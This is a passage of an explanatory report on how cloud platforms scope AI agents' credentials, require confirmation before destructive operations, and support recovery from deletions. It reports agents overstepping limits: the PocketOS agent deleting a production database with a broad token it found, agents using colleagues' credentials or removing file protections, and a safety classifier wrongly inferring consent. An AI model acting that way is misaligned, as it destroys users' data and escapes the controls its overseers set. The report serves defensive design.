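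Microsoft and Google have built separate identities for agents. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent receives a token from the application where the user signed in, then exchanges it for one that lets it act on the user's behalf, with no more access than the user has. Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* describes Google Cloud's version, which builds on SPIFFE and distinguishes agents working on their own from agents working for a user. IAM, or identity and access management, is the system where cloud customers write their access rules. Google had made these agent identities generally available for one of its hosting products and was still previewing them for another.

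A separate identity helps only if the customer's rules and records use it. Microsoft's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other kinds of identity by default. Agents made from the same blueprint, Microsoft's template for agent identities, inherit permissions from it. Administrators therefore don't have to approve each agent separately, but one excessive grant to the blueprint reaches every agent made from it.

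Railway says its MCP server rejects project tokens, the most narrowly scoped tokens in its dashboard, because it needs a user identity for billing and audit records. This requirement makes a person accountable, but it rules out the simplest way to confine an agent to staging.

### What platforms issue by default

The six platforms below all offer some way to narrow an agent's access. They differ in what happens when nobody uses it.

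| Platform | What the agent has unless somebody narrows it | Controls for agents or MCP |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Whatever role the developer has configured | Labels on requests made through AWS's own MCP servers, which customers can use in deny rules |
| Google Cloud | The caller's permissions, but MCP calls also need a separate permission | Optional rules by service, tool or read-only status |
| Microsoft | The roles and permissions granted to the agent's identity | Powerful roles that nobody can give an agent |
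| GitHub | Whatever the user's token allows, which for the older type means every repository the user can reach | Optional read-only mode and selection of individual tools |
| Supabase | A scoped token from the dashboard, or full access from the command-line login | A permission for each tool, and optional limits to one project or to reading |
| Railway | The user's own command-line login | A choice of workspaces and projects when connecting through OAuth |

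Microsoft's limits are the hardest to remove. Microsoft says that nobody can make an agent identity a Global Administrator, and that even an administrator can't grant it control of every user account. But agents can still hold roles that Microsoft describes as lower-privileged, including Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Microsoft 365 Backup Administrator. People responsible for a company's email or backups may consider those roles powerful. The blocks apply to Microsoft's directory and its Graph API, which software uses to reach services such as email and user accounts. For servers and databases on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, administrators have to choose a suitably narrow role themselves.

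AWS leaves it to customers to write the rules that limit agents. Its main MCP server can call more than 15,000 AWS operations with the caller's existing credentials. AWS labels each of these requests so that rules can treat them differently. Its example rule lets everyone read stored files but rejects deletions that come through MCP, while the developer can still delete files directly. Customers also have to maintain their rules. AWS later changed how the server handles permissions, and deny rules that rely on the old MCP permissions no longer have any effect.

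On Google Cloud, reading a dataset's description through MCP requires permission to call MCP tools as well as permission to read the dataset. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* gives an example rule that blocks every tool not marked as read-only. An unmarked tool is treated as able to make changes, which is the safer assumption. Rules like this don't work for the MCP server of Resource Manager, the service customers use to organise their projects.

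Supabase changed its defaults after the PocketOS incident, though it didn't present the change as a response. Until August 2026, every personal access token had all the permissions of its owner's account. Supabase then began offering scoped tokens to a small group of customers. At first these tokens didn't work with its MCP server, and Supabase told anyone who needed MCP to create a full-access token. It has since assigned each MCP tool a required permission, and tokens created in the dashboard now have a limited scope by default.

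An agent can still get full access in other ways. Logging in to Supabase's command-line program through the browser creates a token with all the account's rights. The basic MCP configuration in Supabase's code repository doesn't limit the agent to one project or to read-only access, although Supabase recommends both limits and adds them to the URLs its dashboard generates. In read-only mode, the MCP server runs queries as a database user who can't write, so the database rejects deletions. It's less clear what a read-only token allows, because Supabase lists the operation for running queries under both read-only and read-write access. A customer should test whether such a token can delete a row before giving it to an agent.

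GitHub's older "classic" personal tokens can reach every repository that the user can, while its fine-grained tokens can be limited to selected ones. GitHub promises to close the remaining gaps in fine-grained tokens, which include software packages and access to several organisations at once, but for now anyone who needs these features has to use a classic token. When an agent connects with a classic token, GitHub's MCP server hides the tools that the token can't use, according to GitHub (2026). This saves the agent from attempting requests that would fail, but the token still determines what the agent can do. Users can also enable individual tools and combine them with a read-only mode (GitHub, 2025).

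GitLab also offers fine-grained tokens. To explain why, it gives the example of a maintainer on 20 projects whose single token can read code, change deployment pipelines and decrypt stored secrets in all of them. Existing GitLab tokens keep working unchanged, as they do at Supabase, so a better default doesn't reduce the permissions of tokens already on developers' machines.

Railway advises software to use the narrowest token that does the job, but on the same page it tells an agent in a user's terminal to use the command-line program with the user's own login, so the easier option still isn't the most narrowly scoped one.

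### Experiments on limiting agents' privileges

Agents given a choice of tools don't reliably pick the one with fewer privileges. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one in over 30 per cent of cases. The test is artificial, because a platform with good defaults wouldn't offer the more powerful tool, but it suggests that offering a less powerful tool alongside it is a weak safeguard.

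Coding tools and agent frameworks often control which tools the model can see. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, an audit of several frameworks, found that by default they don't check whether each call is authorised. Suppose a developer gives an agent a tool for deleting test records. Without that check, the tool may also accept the identifier of a production record.

*Progent* (2025) describes software that a developer wraps around an agent's tools to check every call against a list of rules. The rules can depend on the details of a call, so they could allow deletions in one folder and forbid them elsewhere. A language model can write rules for each user request, then decide after each tool call whether the result justifies changing them.

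Progent enforces its rules strictly, but a person or a model has to write them correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes in such rules, and that a hostile instruction in a tool's output could cause the model to loosen them. Ordinary output might also have this effect, since a model updating its own rules could treat an error message like the one in the 87-table Prisma case as a reason to allow the overriding flag.

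MiniScope limits an agent using the permissions that services already offer. It works out which OAuth scopes include others, then uses an optimisation program to choose among the combinations that would let the agent do its task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the program minimises a penalty that MiniScope's designers assign to permissions, and that they don't discuss whether several combinations could be equally good. MiniScope also can't choose a permission that the platform doesn't offer. Supabase, for example, has no scope that would let an agent restart a project without also letting it delete the project.

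A third design, CapScope, described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a limit on the agent's permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output. If the agent delegates work to sub-agents, it can pass on only permissions within that limit. Software around the coding tool blocks calls that exceed the limit and returns the reason to the model. Setting the limit early prevents misleading text in the project from raising it, but someone has to predict what the task will need, and a limit that is too narrow blocks legitimate work.

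Research hasn't yet established how much useful work such limits prevent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no agreed way to evaluate these systems. It recommends measuring wrongly blocked requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as how many attacks a system stops. The other measures matter because a system could stop every attack by blocking every request. The emphasis on attacks also fits ordinary mistakes poorly, because the user's request is honest and nothing in the agent's input looks hostile.

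Progent, MiniScope and CapScope all run on the agent's side, where they can take account of the task, whereas a platform receives only the request. But an agent-side limit applies only to calls that pass through it, and the customer has to install it.

### Another way to the same data

An agent has the combined permissions of every credential it can reach. If an agent with the two-pair domain token finds the account-wide token in a file, it can use all 360 pairs. The PocketOS agent used a broad token it found this way, and agents in Lim and Neo's tests sometimes used a colleague's credential. Making tokens narrow by default reduces this risk mainly by leaving fewer broad tokens for an agent to find.

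The broader access may come from something other than a token. An agent that can run shell commands can use AWS's command-line program instead of its MCP server. The request then carries no MCP label, so a rule that blocks deletions through MCP doesn't apply. AWS acknowledges this and recommends removing the deletion permission from the underlying role, which blocks both routes. The permissions on a Supabase token also don't restrict commands that log in with the database password. Both Prisma deletions used that kind of login, so no change to the platform's tokens would have stopped them.

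Narrow credentials can also add up to broad access. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes an agent that reads server measurements, queries a database, files tickets and sends messages. Each of its four credentials may be suitably narrow, but the agent holds them all at once. He proposes a broker that issues one credential for each step, such as one that allows the agent to read measurements and expires after 60 seconds. The part of the broker that approves requests never sees the credentials. Hartman teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training company, and has submitted the design as an early draft to the body that publishes internet standards. His article explains how the broker should work but reports no measurements of its performance.

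### The right scope and the wrong deletion

Some tasks, such as clearing out temporary files, require permission to delete. AWS warns that an agent doing this task could mistake production data for temporary data. A scope limited to the folder for temporary files would protect everything else, but not a file in that folder that somebody still needed.

Repairing a database's structure raises the same problem. Even if the agent works only in development, a person or a program eventually has to apply the change to production. Scope can determine who applies it and with which credential, but a permitted change can still be a bad idea, so the customer also needs a review beforehand or a way to recover afterwards.

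### When narrow tokens get in the way

Each additional kind of token is another thing people and agents can get wrong. In the Railway forum thread *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*, veveeavatar reported that an agent's requests failed both through the command-line program and directly through the API. Railway replied that project tokens must be sent in a different request header and need a different setting in the command-line program. They also fail the simple test request used to look up whose account it is. None of this is especially difficult, but a customer who has just seen a correct token fail has a reason to try a broader one.

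When Railway's API denies a request, it can still return 200, the standard HTTP status code for success, and put the refusal in the body of the response. Railway tells developers to check the body. An agent or script that reads only the status code could mistake a refusal for a completed operation.

Sometimes a narrow token doesn't give enough access for the task. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao had created a token for one workspace, not realising that it differed from an account-wide token. A reply explained that the resources needed the account-wide token, and switching to it solved the problem. Supabase's early advice to use full-access tokens for MCP also led everyone who wanted to connect an agent towards broader access, and GitHub's remaining gaps still lead some users to choose classic tokens.

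Giving a token more access than it needs is sensible when the token is hard to correct later. Supabase doesn't let customers change a token's access after creating it, so someone who leaves out a permission has to delete the token, make a new one and replace it wherever it was in use. Many people will select a few extra permissions to avoid this. Supabase shows a summary of the access and an overall risk level before it creates the token, which should at least make excessive access visible.

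MCP recommends that agents start with minimal access and ask for more when they need it. This suits tasks that nobody can fully predict, but it gives users more requests to read, and a user who approves each one without reading it gives the agent a broad token anyway.

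## When does a confirmation step stop a destructive operation?

After Crane published his account of the PocketOS deletion, developers objected to his demand for a confirmation step. They pointed out that an API has no dialog box where a person could type DELETE. One program sends a request to another, often with nobody watching, so if the platform asked for confirmation, the agent could just give it.

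A confirmation step is no barrier if the agent can complete it, but an API can require something that only a person has. Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, has a setting called MFA Delete (MFA stands for multi-factor authentication). When a customer turns it on, a request to permanently delete a stored version of a file fails unless it includes the code shown on an authentication device, according to AWS's *Deleting an object from an MFA delete-enabled bucket*. The code goes in a request header, and AWS notes that the feature works only through the API and the command line, not in the web console.

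MFA Delete still leaves a gap because the header contains the device's serial number and the code, but nothing about the file. A person who reads the code out to an agent therefore authorises whatever deletion the agent sends with it. A safer design shows the person what the platform is about to destroy and ties their approval to that operation.

### Holding the request

The full mechanism has five steps.

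1. The agent sends a deletion request. The platform checks the token and its scope as usual, recognises the operation as destructive, and stores the request instead of running it.
2. The platform looks up what the request would destroy and returns a description based on its own records.
3. The platform sends the same description to a different principal (an identity that it can tell apart from the agent's) through a channel the agent cannot use, such as an app on a person's phone.
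4. That person approves or refuses exactly those parameters. A request to delete another volume, or the same volume with a different option, needs a new approval.
5. The platform checks that the description is still accurate and carries out the request once. If nobody answers before the deadline, the request expires and the data stays where it is.

On an imaginary hosting platform, the response to the PocketOS request might have looked like this:

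```json
{
  "status": "held_for_approval",
  "operation": "volumeDelete",
  "resource": "customer-database",
  "environment": "production",
  "also_destroys": ["all backups of this volume"],
  "expires_in": "4 hours"
}
```

The real request identified the volume only by a long string of letters and digits. If his coding tool had shown Crane that string, he might not have recognised it, but he would have recognised the name of his production database. The platform has a record of the name, the environment and which backups depend on the volume, while a coding tool may have only the command.

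The platform should write the description in a confirmation request because the agent may be wrong about what it is deleting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the agent had written a confirmation request, it would probably have said it was cancelling the user's job, whereas a description based on the cluster's records could have named the job's real owner.

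The approver can be the person who gave the agent its task, as long as the platform can distinguish their approval from the agent's requests. Requiring them to sign in with a security key makes this possible. An emailed code doesn't work if the agent can read the inbox, and neither does an approval page in a browser the agent controls. Like any check on the platform's API, the confirmation step doesn't stop commands sent straight to a database.

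### Who enforces each kind of confirmation

Several existing features ask for confirmation, but many of them leave the decision to software on the customer's side.

| Type of confirmation | Who enforces it | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in a coding tool | The coding tool | Requests from other software, and sessions where the user has turned prompts off |
| MCP tool annotation | Nobody, unless the coding tool acts on it | Coding tools that ignore it, and direct API requests |
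| MCP elicitation through a form | The MCP server requires an answer, but the coding tool supplies it | Answers that no person gave, and direct API requests |
| MCP elicitation through a web page | The MCP server | Direct API requests, unless the API makes the same check |
| Deletion-protection flag | The platform | Anyone whose credential can turn the flag off |
| Code from a person's device | The platform | A person who supplies the code without checking the request |
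| Multi-party approval | The platform | Operations outside the feature, and approvers who make the same mistake |

MCP's annotations, such as the marks Railway puts on destructive tools, are only hints. The default is to assume that a tool with no annotations can make destructive changes, but many servers leave the annotations out, and coding tools differ in how strictly they follow the defaults (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The same post says the annotations "aren't enforcement" and recommends firmer controls for anything that needs a guarantee.

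An annotation also describes a tool in general, so a tool for deleting databases has the same annotation whether the agent is about to delete yesterday's test copy or the only copy of a company's bookings. At the time of the post, in March 2026, no coding tool showed annotations as context in its approval prompts.

According to the current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), there "SHOULD" always be a person who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a coding tool can meet the specification's requirements without ever asking anyone for confirmation.

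Elicitation is stronger because the server itself asks for information before it completes a tool call. In form mode, the coding tool shows the user a form and returns the answer with "accept", "decline" or "cancel", so the platform has to trust that a person chose the response. In URL mode, the coding tool asks for permission to open a web page, where the user deals directly with the server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) explains that "accept" here means only that the user agreed to open the page. The server has to check whether the user finished the interaction there.

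A platform could build a held request on URL mode. Its MCP server would respond to the deletion call with a request for more input, then open a page that describes the deletion and requires a security key. The specification already requires servers to tie each elicitation to a particular user. However, it presents URL mode as a way to handle credentials and payments, and doesn't require it for deletions. A coding tool may support only forms, in which case the server isn't allowed to send it a URL-mode request. The platform would then have to refuse the deletion or contact the user some other way.

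AWS and Google Cloud both offer deletion-protection flags for databases, like the one Grigorev turned on after losing his. The platform enforces the flag, so it can stop a script that is about to delete the wrong database. But an agent whose credential also lets it turn the flag off can do that and then delete the database. Agents in Lim and Neo's tests removed file protections in much the same way. The flag works as a confirmation only if the customer reserves permission to turn it off for someone other than the agent.

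MFA Delete avoids this weakness. AWS's *Configuring MFA delete* lists two operations that need the code: permanently deleting a version of a file, and changing whether S3 keeps old versions. An agent without the code therefore can't get around the safeguard by turning off versioning.

### What platforms enforce over the API today

The closest existing feature to a held request is AWS's Multi-party approval. *What is Multi-party approval?* describes how a requester asks to run a protected operation and waits while a team of approvers reviews the request. *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* explains that the session ends when enough members approve or refuse, or when time runs out. An administrator also needs the team's approval to change its membership, so one compromised or careless administrator can't quietly appoint new approvers.

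Since May 2026, AWS has required approvers to enter a six-digit code, sent to their registered email address, whenever they vote. The requirement covers every existing and new session for these vaults, and customers don't have to configure anything (AWS, 2026). This is a good default, but it protects the vote only if the agent can't read the approver's email.

AWS Backup uses the feature to control access to logically air-gapped vaults, which are backup stores with additional protection. It does not generally require approval for deleting databases. To use the feature, customers are told by AWS to create a separate organisation for recovery, set up identities there and share the approval team with each account that owns a vault. A large company may already have people to do this work, but a firm the size of PocketOS probably doesn't.

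MFA Delete is also optional, and customers set it for each bucket, S3's name for a container of files. Only the account's root user can use it to delete versions, so an agent with an ordinary credential can't permanently delete anything, even if somebody gives it the code. But a person then has to use the account's most powerful login even for routine maintenance, which is a poor fit for a team trying to keep powerful credentials out of reach.

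Railway responded to PocketOS by delaying deletions rather than requiring approval for them. Its dashboard asks users to confirm project deletions, and it collects proposed changes so that users can review the differences before anything happens. Abdelwahab says that Railway's own agent, which runs in the dashboard and the command-line program, stages every destructive operation for this kind of review. The agent at PocketOS used the API, where an outside agent with a token can send a request without going through that review.

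A delay has some advantages over a held request, because existing scripts keep working and nobody has to answer a message at night. Confirmation matters more when the deletion itself causes serious harm, as it can by taking down a live service, or when nobody is likely to notice it in time.

### Whether people read what they approve

Even a perfectly enforced confirmation fails if the approver agrees without reading it. The most detailed public figures on approvals come from Anthropic. Its coding tool, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

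People who approve almost every command may still be reading them, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. If two requests in 400 were wrong, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.5 per cent. Anthropic's figures for plans are more informative, because users rejected 39 per cent of those that Claude Code presented for approval. They may have rejected many because they wanted a different design, not because anything was dangerous, but they evidently read the plans.

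Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and didn't know which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

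The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with people getting used to prompts and no longer reading them. But testers who approve everything quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain some of the difference.

Getting used to prompts can't explain most of the failures, though, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. They had none of their own data at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. The owner of a production database would probably take more care, but how much more is unknown. The difference matters a great deal for platforms, because their confirmations would be rarer and would concern real data.

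The experiment also tested Claude Code's auto mode, an alternative to human approval in which a model called a classifier blocks any action it judges dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped 943. The company that ran the comparison was also promoting auto mode, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is too large for a modest bias to reverse.

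The classifier does worse on the mistakes that matter most here, in which an agent goes beyond what its user wanted. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 real cases of this, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A platform that held the request and asked about that specific operation would not have to infer consent from an earlier conversation.

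Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Users who keep the default will see fewer prompts, so the platform's confirmation may be the only one they see before a deletion.

Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks.

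Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Kai, an engineer, built a prototype that sent only sensitive actions to Slack for a person to review. Engineers disliked constant prompts, but the company thought it was too dangerous to skip permissions entirely. Kai dropped the prototype when auto mode became available and uses auto mode for all of his coding. He still switches back to manual review when Claude Code comments on a colleague's work. This is one person's experience, published on a vendor's website, but it suggests that people who dislike routine prompts may still want to check actions that affect others.

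In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo compare frequent approval requests to MFA bombing, in which an attacker with a stolen password triggers repeated login notifications until the victim approves one to make them stop. They argue that users learn to click "allow" reflexively when agents ask too often. The approval then no longer shows that anyone accepted responsibility for the action.

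The comparison is plausible, although Fisher and Galluzzo report no experiment of their own, and an attacker trying to exhaust someone differs from an agent that asks too many questions. As a remedy, they point to approved "flight plans", which AI model providers are developing. A person approves a set of actions in advance instead of answering a question at every step. They describe this as an emerging practice for which standards may not exist yet.

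### Showing the reviewer fewer requests

An invented example shows why a platform might hold only destructive requests for review. Suppose an agent sends 400 requests a week, of which two are wrong. A reviewer who sees all 400 gets tired and catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones, so an average of 1.4 get through each week. Another reviewer sees only the ten destructive requests, which include both wrong ones, and catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones, so the average falls to 0.2.

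In general,

missed requests = wrong requests × (1 − share the reviewer sees × share the reviewer catches)

Changing the assumptions gives quite different results:

| What the reviewer sees | Share of errors caught among those seen | Wrong requests missed per week |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 requests | 30% | 1.4 |
| Ten destructive requests, including both wrong ones | 90% | 0.2 |
| Ten destructive requests, including one wrong one | 90% | 1.1 |
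| Ten destructive requests, including both wrong ones | 17% | 1.7 |

The third row shows the result when the platform fails to recognise one of the wrong requests as destructive. On these figures, the selective reviewer misses fewer errors only if the platform shows them more than a third of the wrong requests. The errors they never see may be less serious, however, because the platform should omit only operations that are easy to reverse.

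The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands early in a session. If people reviewing deletions did no better, a reviewer who saw only ten requests would do worse than the tired reviewer in the first row. No published experiment supports the 90 per cent figure or measures how well people review rare requests that clearly name their own production data. A platform that introduced held requests could measure this by recording how often approvers refuse a deletion and how often they later ask for the data back.

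The wording of a confirmation request probably matters as much as the number of requests. A request to approve *terraform destroy* that didn't name the production database would not have helped Grigorev, even if it had been the only request he saw that week.

### When nobody is there to approve

Companies use automated pipelines to build, test and deploy software, often at night. A pipeline might create a temporary database, run tests on it and then delete it. If the platform held that deletion, the pipeline would stop or leave the database running, and the company would have to pay for it. A script that expected the database to be gone might also try to create another with the same name and fail.

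AWS customers already face this problem. iCompaas, a vendor, warns on its support site that some scripts and AWS services may stop working when a customer requires MFA Delete. A pipeline that deletes 50 test databases a night would also send 350 approval requests a week, which could bring back the fatigue that selective review was supposed to prevent.

Platforms can avoid much of this by sorting operations by risk. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because users can review those edits in the version history. A classifier examines most other actions. A hosting platform could similarly run read requests immediately, delay deletions that it can undo, and ask for confirmation only before permanently destroying production data.

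A platform that asks for confirmation less often interrupts less harmless work but also misses more of the destructive operations. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in a test of 10,000. A second stage reduced this to 0.4 per cent. In a week of 400 harmless requests, that would mean one or two unnecessary interruptions instead of 34. But the second stage also raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. A platform with a fixed list of operations wouldn't face exactly this trade-off, but it would still have to choose between holding too many requests and missing some destructive ones.

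Pre-approved plans suit repeated jobs. A person could approve a rule that lets a pipeline delete test databases older than a day, up to 60 each night. The platform would carry out requests that match the rule and hold everything else. The platform must enforce the plan on its own servers, because a plan that only the agent has works like any other written instruction.

Prisma 8, a new version of the database tool involved in two of the earlier incidents, narrows what such an approval covers. When it runs without a person present and a change would destroy data, it stops and lists the operations responsible. A developer can accept them with a flag, which Madden says covers only the operations in the current plan. The older version's flag accepted any data loss the command caused. An agent can use the new flag too, so the flag limits the damage from a mistaken approval but doesn't ensure that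 a person gave it. Madden's company also planned a service that would try each change on a copy of the production database before anyone applied it, so that the pipeline could find problems without waiting for an approver.

Agents are harder to cover with a plan than pipelines are. A plan detailed enough to list every deletion may be out of date after a few steps, and a looser one may permit a deletion that nobody expected. A reasonable compromise is to approve routine steps in advance and hold any destructive request outside them for approval. If nobody answers, the agent should receive a clear refusal. For example, when Claude Code runs in auto mode with no user to consult, it ends the session after repeated blocks instead of waiting indefinitely.

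Test environments are the easiest to exempt from confirmation, since developers expect to delete them. The platform should base the exemption on the resource rather than the token, because an agent that found an exempt pipeline token in a file could delete anything without approval. The platform also has to check the real target of each request. In the 87-table Prisma case, relying on a project label would have wrongly exempted the deletion, because the project's settings pointed at production.

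Customers would need to label their environments, and some will forget. Treating unlabelled resources as production is safer, although it produces extra approval requests until somebody labels them. Changing a label from production to test should also require approval, because an agent could otherwise remove the protection by relabelling a database before deleting it.

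## What can be recovered, and what should a platform promise?

If an agent's token permits a deletion and nobody stops the request, the customer needs a copy of the data that the deletion didn't reach. Platforms protect data in several ways, listed roughly in order of how much each survives.

| Protection | A bad change to the data | Deletion of the file, volume or database | An agent with an administrator's credential |
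|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | No | Yes, until the waiting period ends | Only if the credential can't skip the wait |
| Versioning | Yes | Yes, while the old versions remain | No |
| Snapshots on the same volume | Yes | No | No |
| Point-in-time recovery | Yes | Only if the archive outlives the database | No |
| Separate backups | Yes | Yes | Only if the credential can't reach them |
| Backups that no customer can delete | Yes | Yes | Yes, until they expire |

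### How the protections work

Soft delete postpones the destruction of data instead of copying it. When a customer deletes a volume in Railway's dashboard, the software records a future deletion time, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours (Abdelwahab, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*). If somebody cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise the machine that holds the disk destroys the data. The code in the article deletes the volume immediately if the caller doesn't request a delay, or if the request lacks a user or an identifier for the change. A safer design would wait unless somebody with the right authority asked for immediate deletion.

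Versioning keeps a file's old contents after an overwrite or deletion. It can help with mistakes that nobody notices for months, but an agent whose credential lets it delete old versions can still destroy the file permanently.

A snapshot records the state of a disk at one moment. Railway's *Backups* describes daily snapshots kept for six days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89. These are copy-on-write snapshots, which share unchanged data with the volume and so take up little extra storage. They can reverse a dropped table or a bad migration (a change to the database's structure), but they aren't independent copies.

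Point-in-time recovery (PITR) combines periodic full backups with a log of every change since. To restore a table that somebody dropped at 14:03, the software loads the latest full backup before then and replays the log up to 14:02. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* keeps about four weeks of history for Postgres databases and seven days for MySQL. It restores into a new database and leaves the old one in place, so choosing the wrong moment doesn't overwrite any data.

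Railway stores the point-in-time recovery (PITR) archive in a separate storage bucket, but the bucket's credential allows writing as well as reading. Railway warns that anyone who can see the restored database's settings can write to the original's archive. Turning PITR off for a single database deletes the archive by default once the user deploys the change.

A separate backup is kept in another account or with another company, behind a different credential. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends regular exports and says that only offsite exports survive the deletion of a project or volume. However, its example puts the exports in a bucket in the same project. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which is better for a customer worried about losing the whole project. The export script shouldn't have a credential that can delete old exports.

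Some platforms offer backups that no customer can delete. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) describes "write once, read many" backups, which no user, role or agent can alter or remove, not even the account's administrator. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, is promoting its own product, but the design addresses the problem because an agent may need broad rights over the live data and still be unable to delete the backups.

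### Why extra copies may not help

Suppose a customer has a 1 in 100 chance of losing a database in a given year, and the same chance of losing its backup. If the two losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If one command deletes both, the chance is still 1 in 100, and ten more snapshots on the same volume wouldn't reduce it.

Railway's deletion process ends with a recursive destroy command in ZFS, the file system on its machines. The command removes both the volume and its snapshots.

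Copies on different disks can also be lost together if one credential can delete both. AWS lets customers keep a deleted database's automated backups, but AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* gives a command that removes them. The web console prompts the user to type "delete me" first. An agent with sufficient permissions could use one command to delete the database and another to delete its backups.

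A copy can also survive but be invisible to its owner, as Abdelwahab says happened at PocketOS.

### Measuring the loss

A recovery point objective (RPO) limits how much recent data a customer may lose for good, measured in time. A recovery time objective (RTO) limits how long restoration may take. The RPO runs backwards from the deletion and the RTO runs forwards:

```
newest usable copy ---- data lost ---- deletion ---- recovery time ---- data back in use
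                        (RPO)                        (RTO)
```

PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. If its platform had promised and met a recovery point objective (RPO) of 24 hours and a recovery time objective (RTO) of 4 hours, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of data and had its database back that night.

| | 24-hour RPO and 4-hour RTO | PocketOS on Saturday morning | PocketOS after Railway's recovery |
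|---|---|---|---|
| Newest usable copy | Thursday afternoon or later | About three months old | Apparently complete |
| Current data back in use | By Friday evening | Not yet | After about two days |

The copy that Crane could reach was about 90 times as old as a 24-hour RPO allows. Meeting both objectives would have restored current bookings before the rental desks opened on Saturday. Crane might still have had to rebuild up to a day's bookings by hand, but that is much less work than rebuilding three months of them.

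These targets were modest, since daily backups are enough for a 24-hour RPO as long as one command can't delete them along with the data. When Railway posted *Point-in-Time Recovery for PostgreSQL* around that time, it did not yet offer PITR and warned that customers relying on snapshots could lose up to a day of data.

The restoration took half an hour, so a 4-hour RTO left three and a half hours to reach an engineer. *Computing* put the outage at 30 hours, still more than seven times the target.

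### GitLab and UniSuper

People and ordinary software caused large deletions long before agents arrived. On 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer who was trying to repair a standby database deleted the live database's files instead. According to GitLab's postmortem, its backups were little help. The daily exports had been failing because the export program was an older version than the database, and the mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab hadn't turned on its hosting provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, and the standby was already empty.

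An engineer had happened to take a snapshot for testing about six hours earlier. Restoring from it took GitLab about 18 hours, mostly because the disks were slow. GitLab lost roughly six hours of changes, affecting about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. That loss would have been within a 24-hour RPO, though only by luck, and the restore would have missed a 4-hour RTO.

In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google later explained that its staff had left a field blank in an internal tool when they set up the private cloud. The tool gave the private cloud a fixed one-year term and, when the term ended, deleted it without notifying UniSuper.

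UniSuper recovered its data from backups in Google's separate file storage and with the help of third-party backup software. But members couldn't use their online accounts for about a week while UniSuper rebuilt the systems that used the data. A soft delete would probably have shortened the outage considerably, because UniSuper noticed the deletion immediately.

### A deletion on Friday evening

A 48-hour soft delete can expire over a weekend before anyone notices the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday, the waiting period ends at 18:00 on Sunday. An employee who notices at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after the deletion, is 15 hours too late. Railway's warning email helps only if somebody reads it over the weekend.

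gcerdas16, in *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, asked for help after accidentally deleting a project between 7 and 10 May 2026. It held the products, customers and orders of a client's online shop. A Railway employee replied that the 48 hours had passed and that Railway kept no snapshots beyond that.

A longer period can run out too. In *Recovering Cloud SQL Database Deleted 9 Days Ago with 7-Day Backup Retention* (2025), a Google Cloud customer missed the end of the seven-day retention period by about two days. Seven days would cover any ordinary weekend and most public holidays, but not a firm's closure from 18:00 on 24 December 2026 to 09:00 on 4 January, which lasts ten days and 15 hours.

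### What platforms publish

Platforms' defaults for recovering a deleted database or volume, listed below, differ so much that experience with one platform is a poor guide to another.

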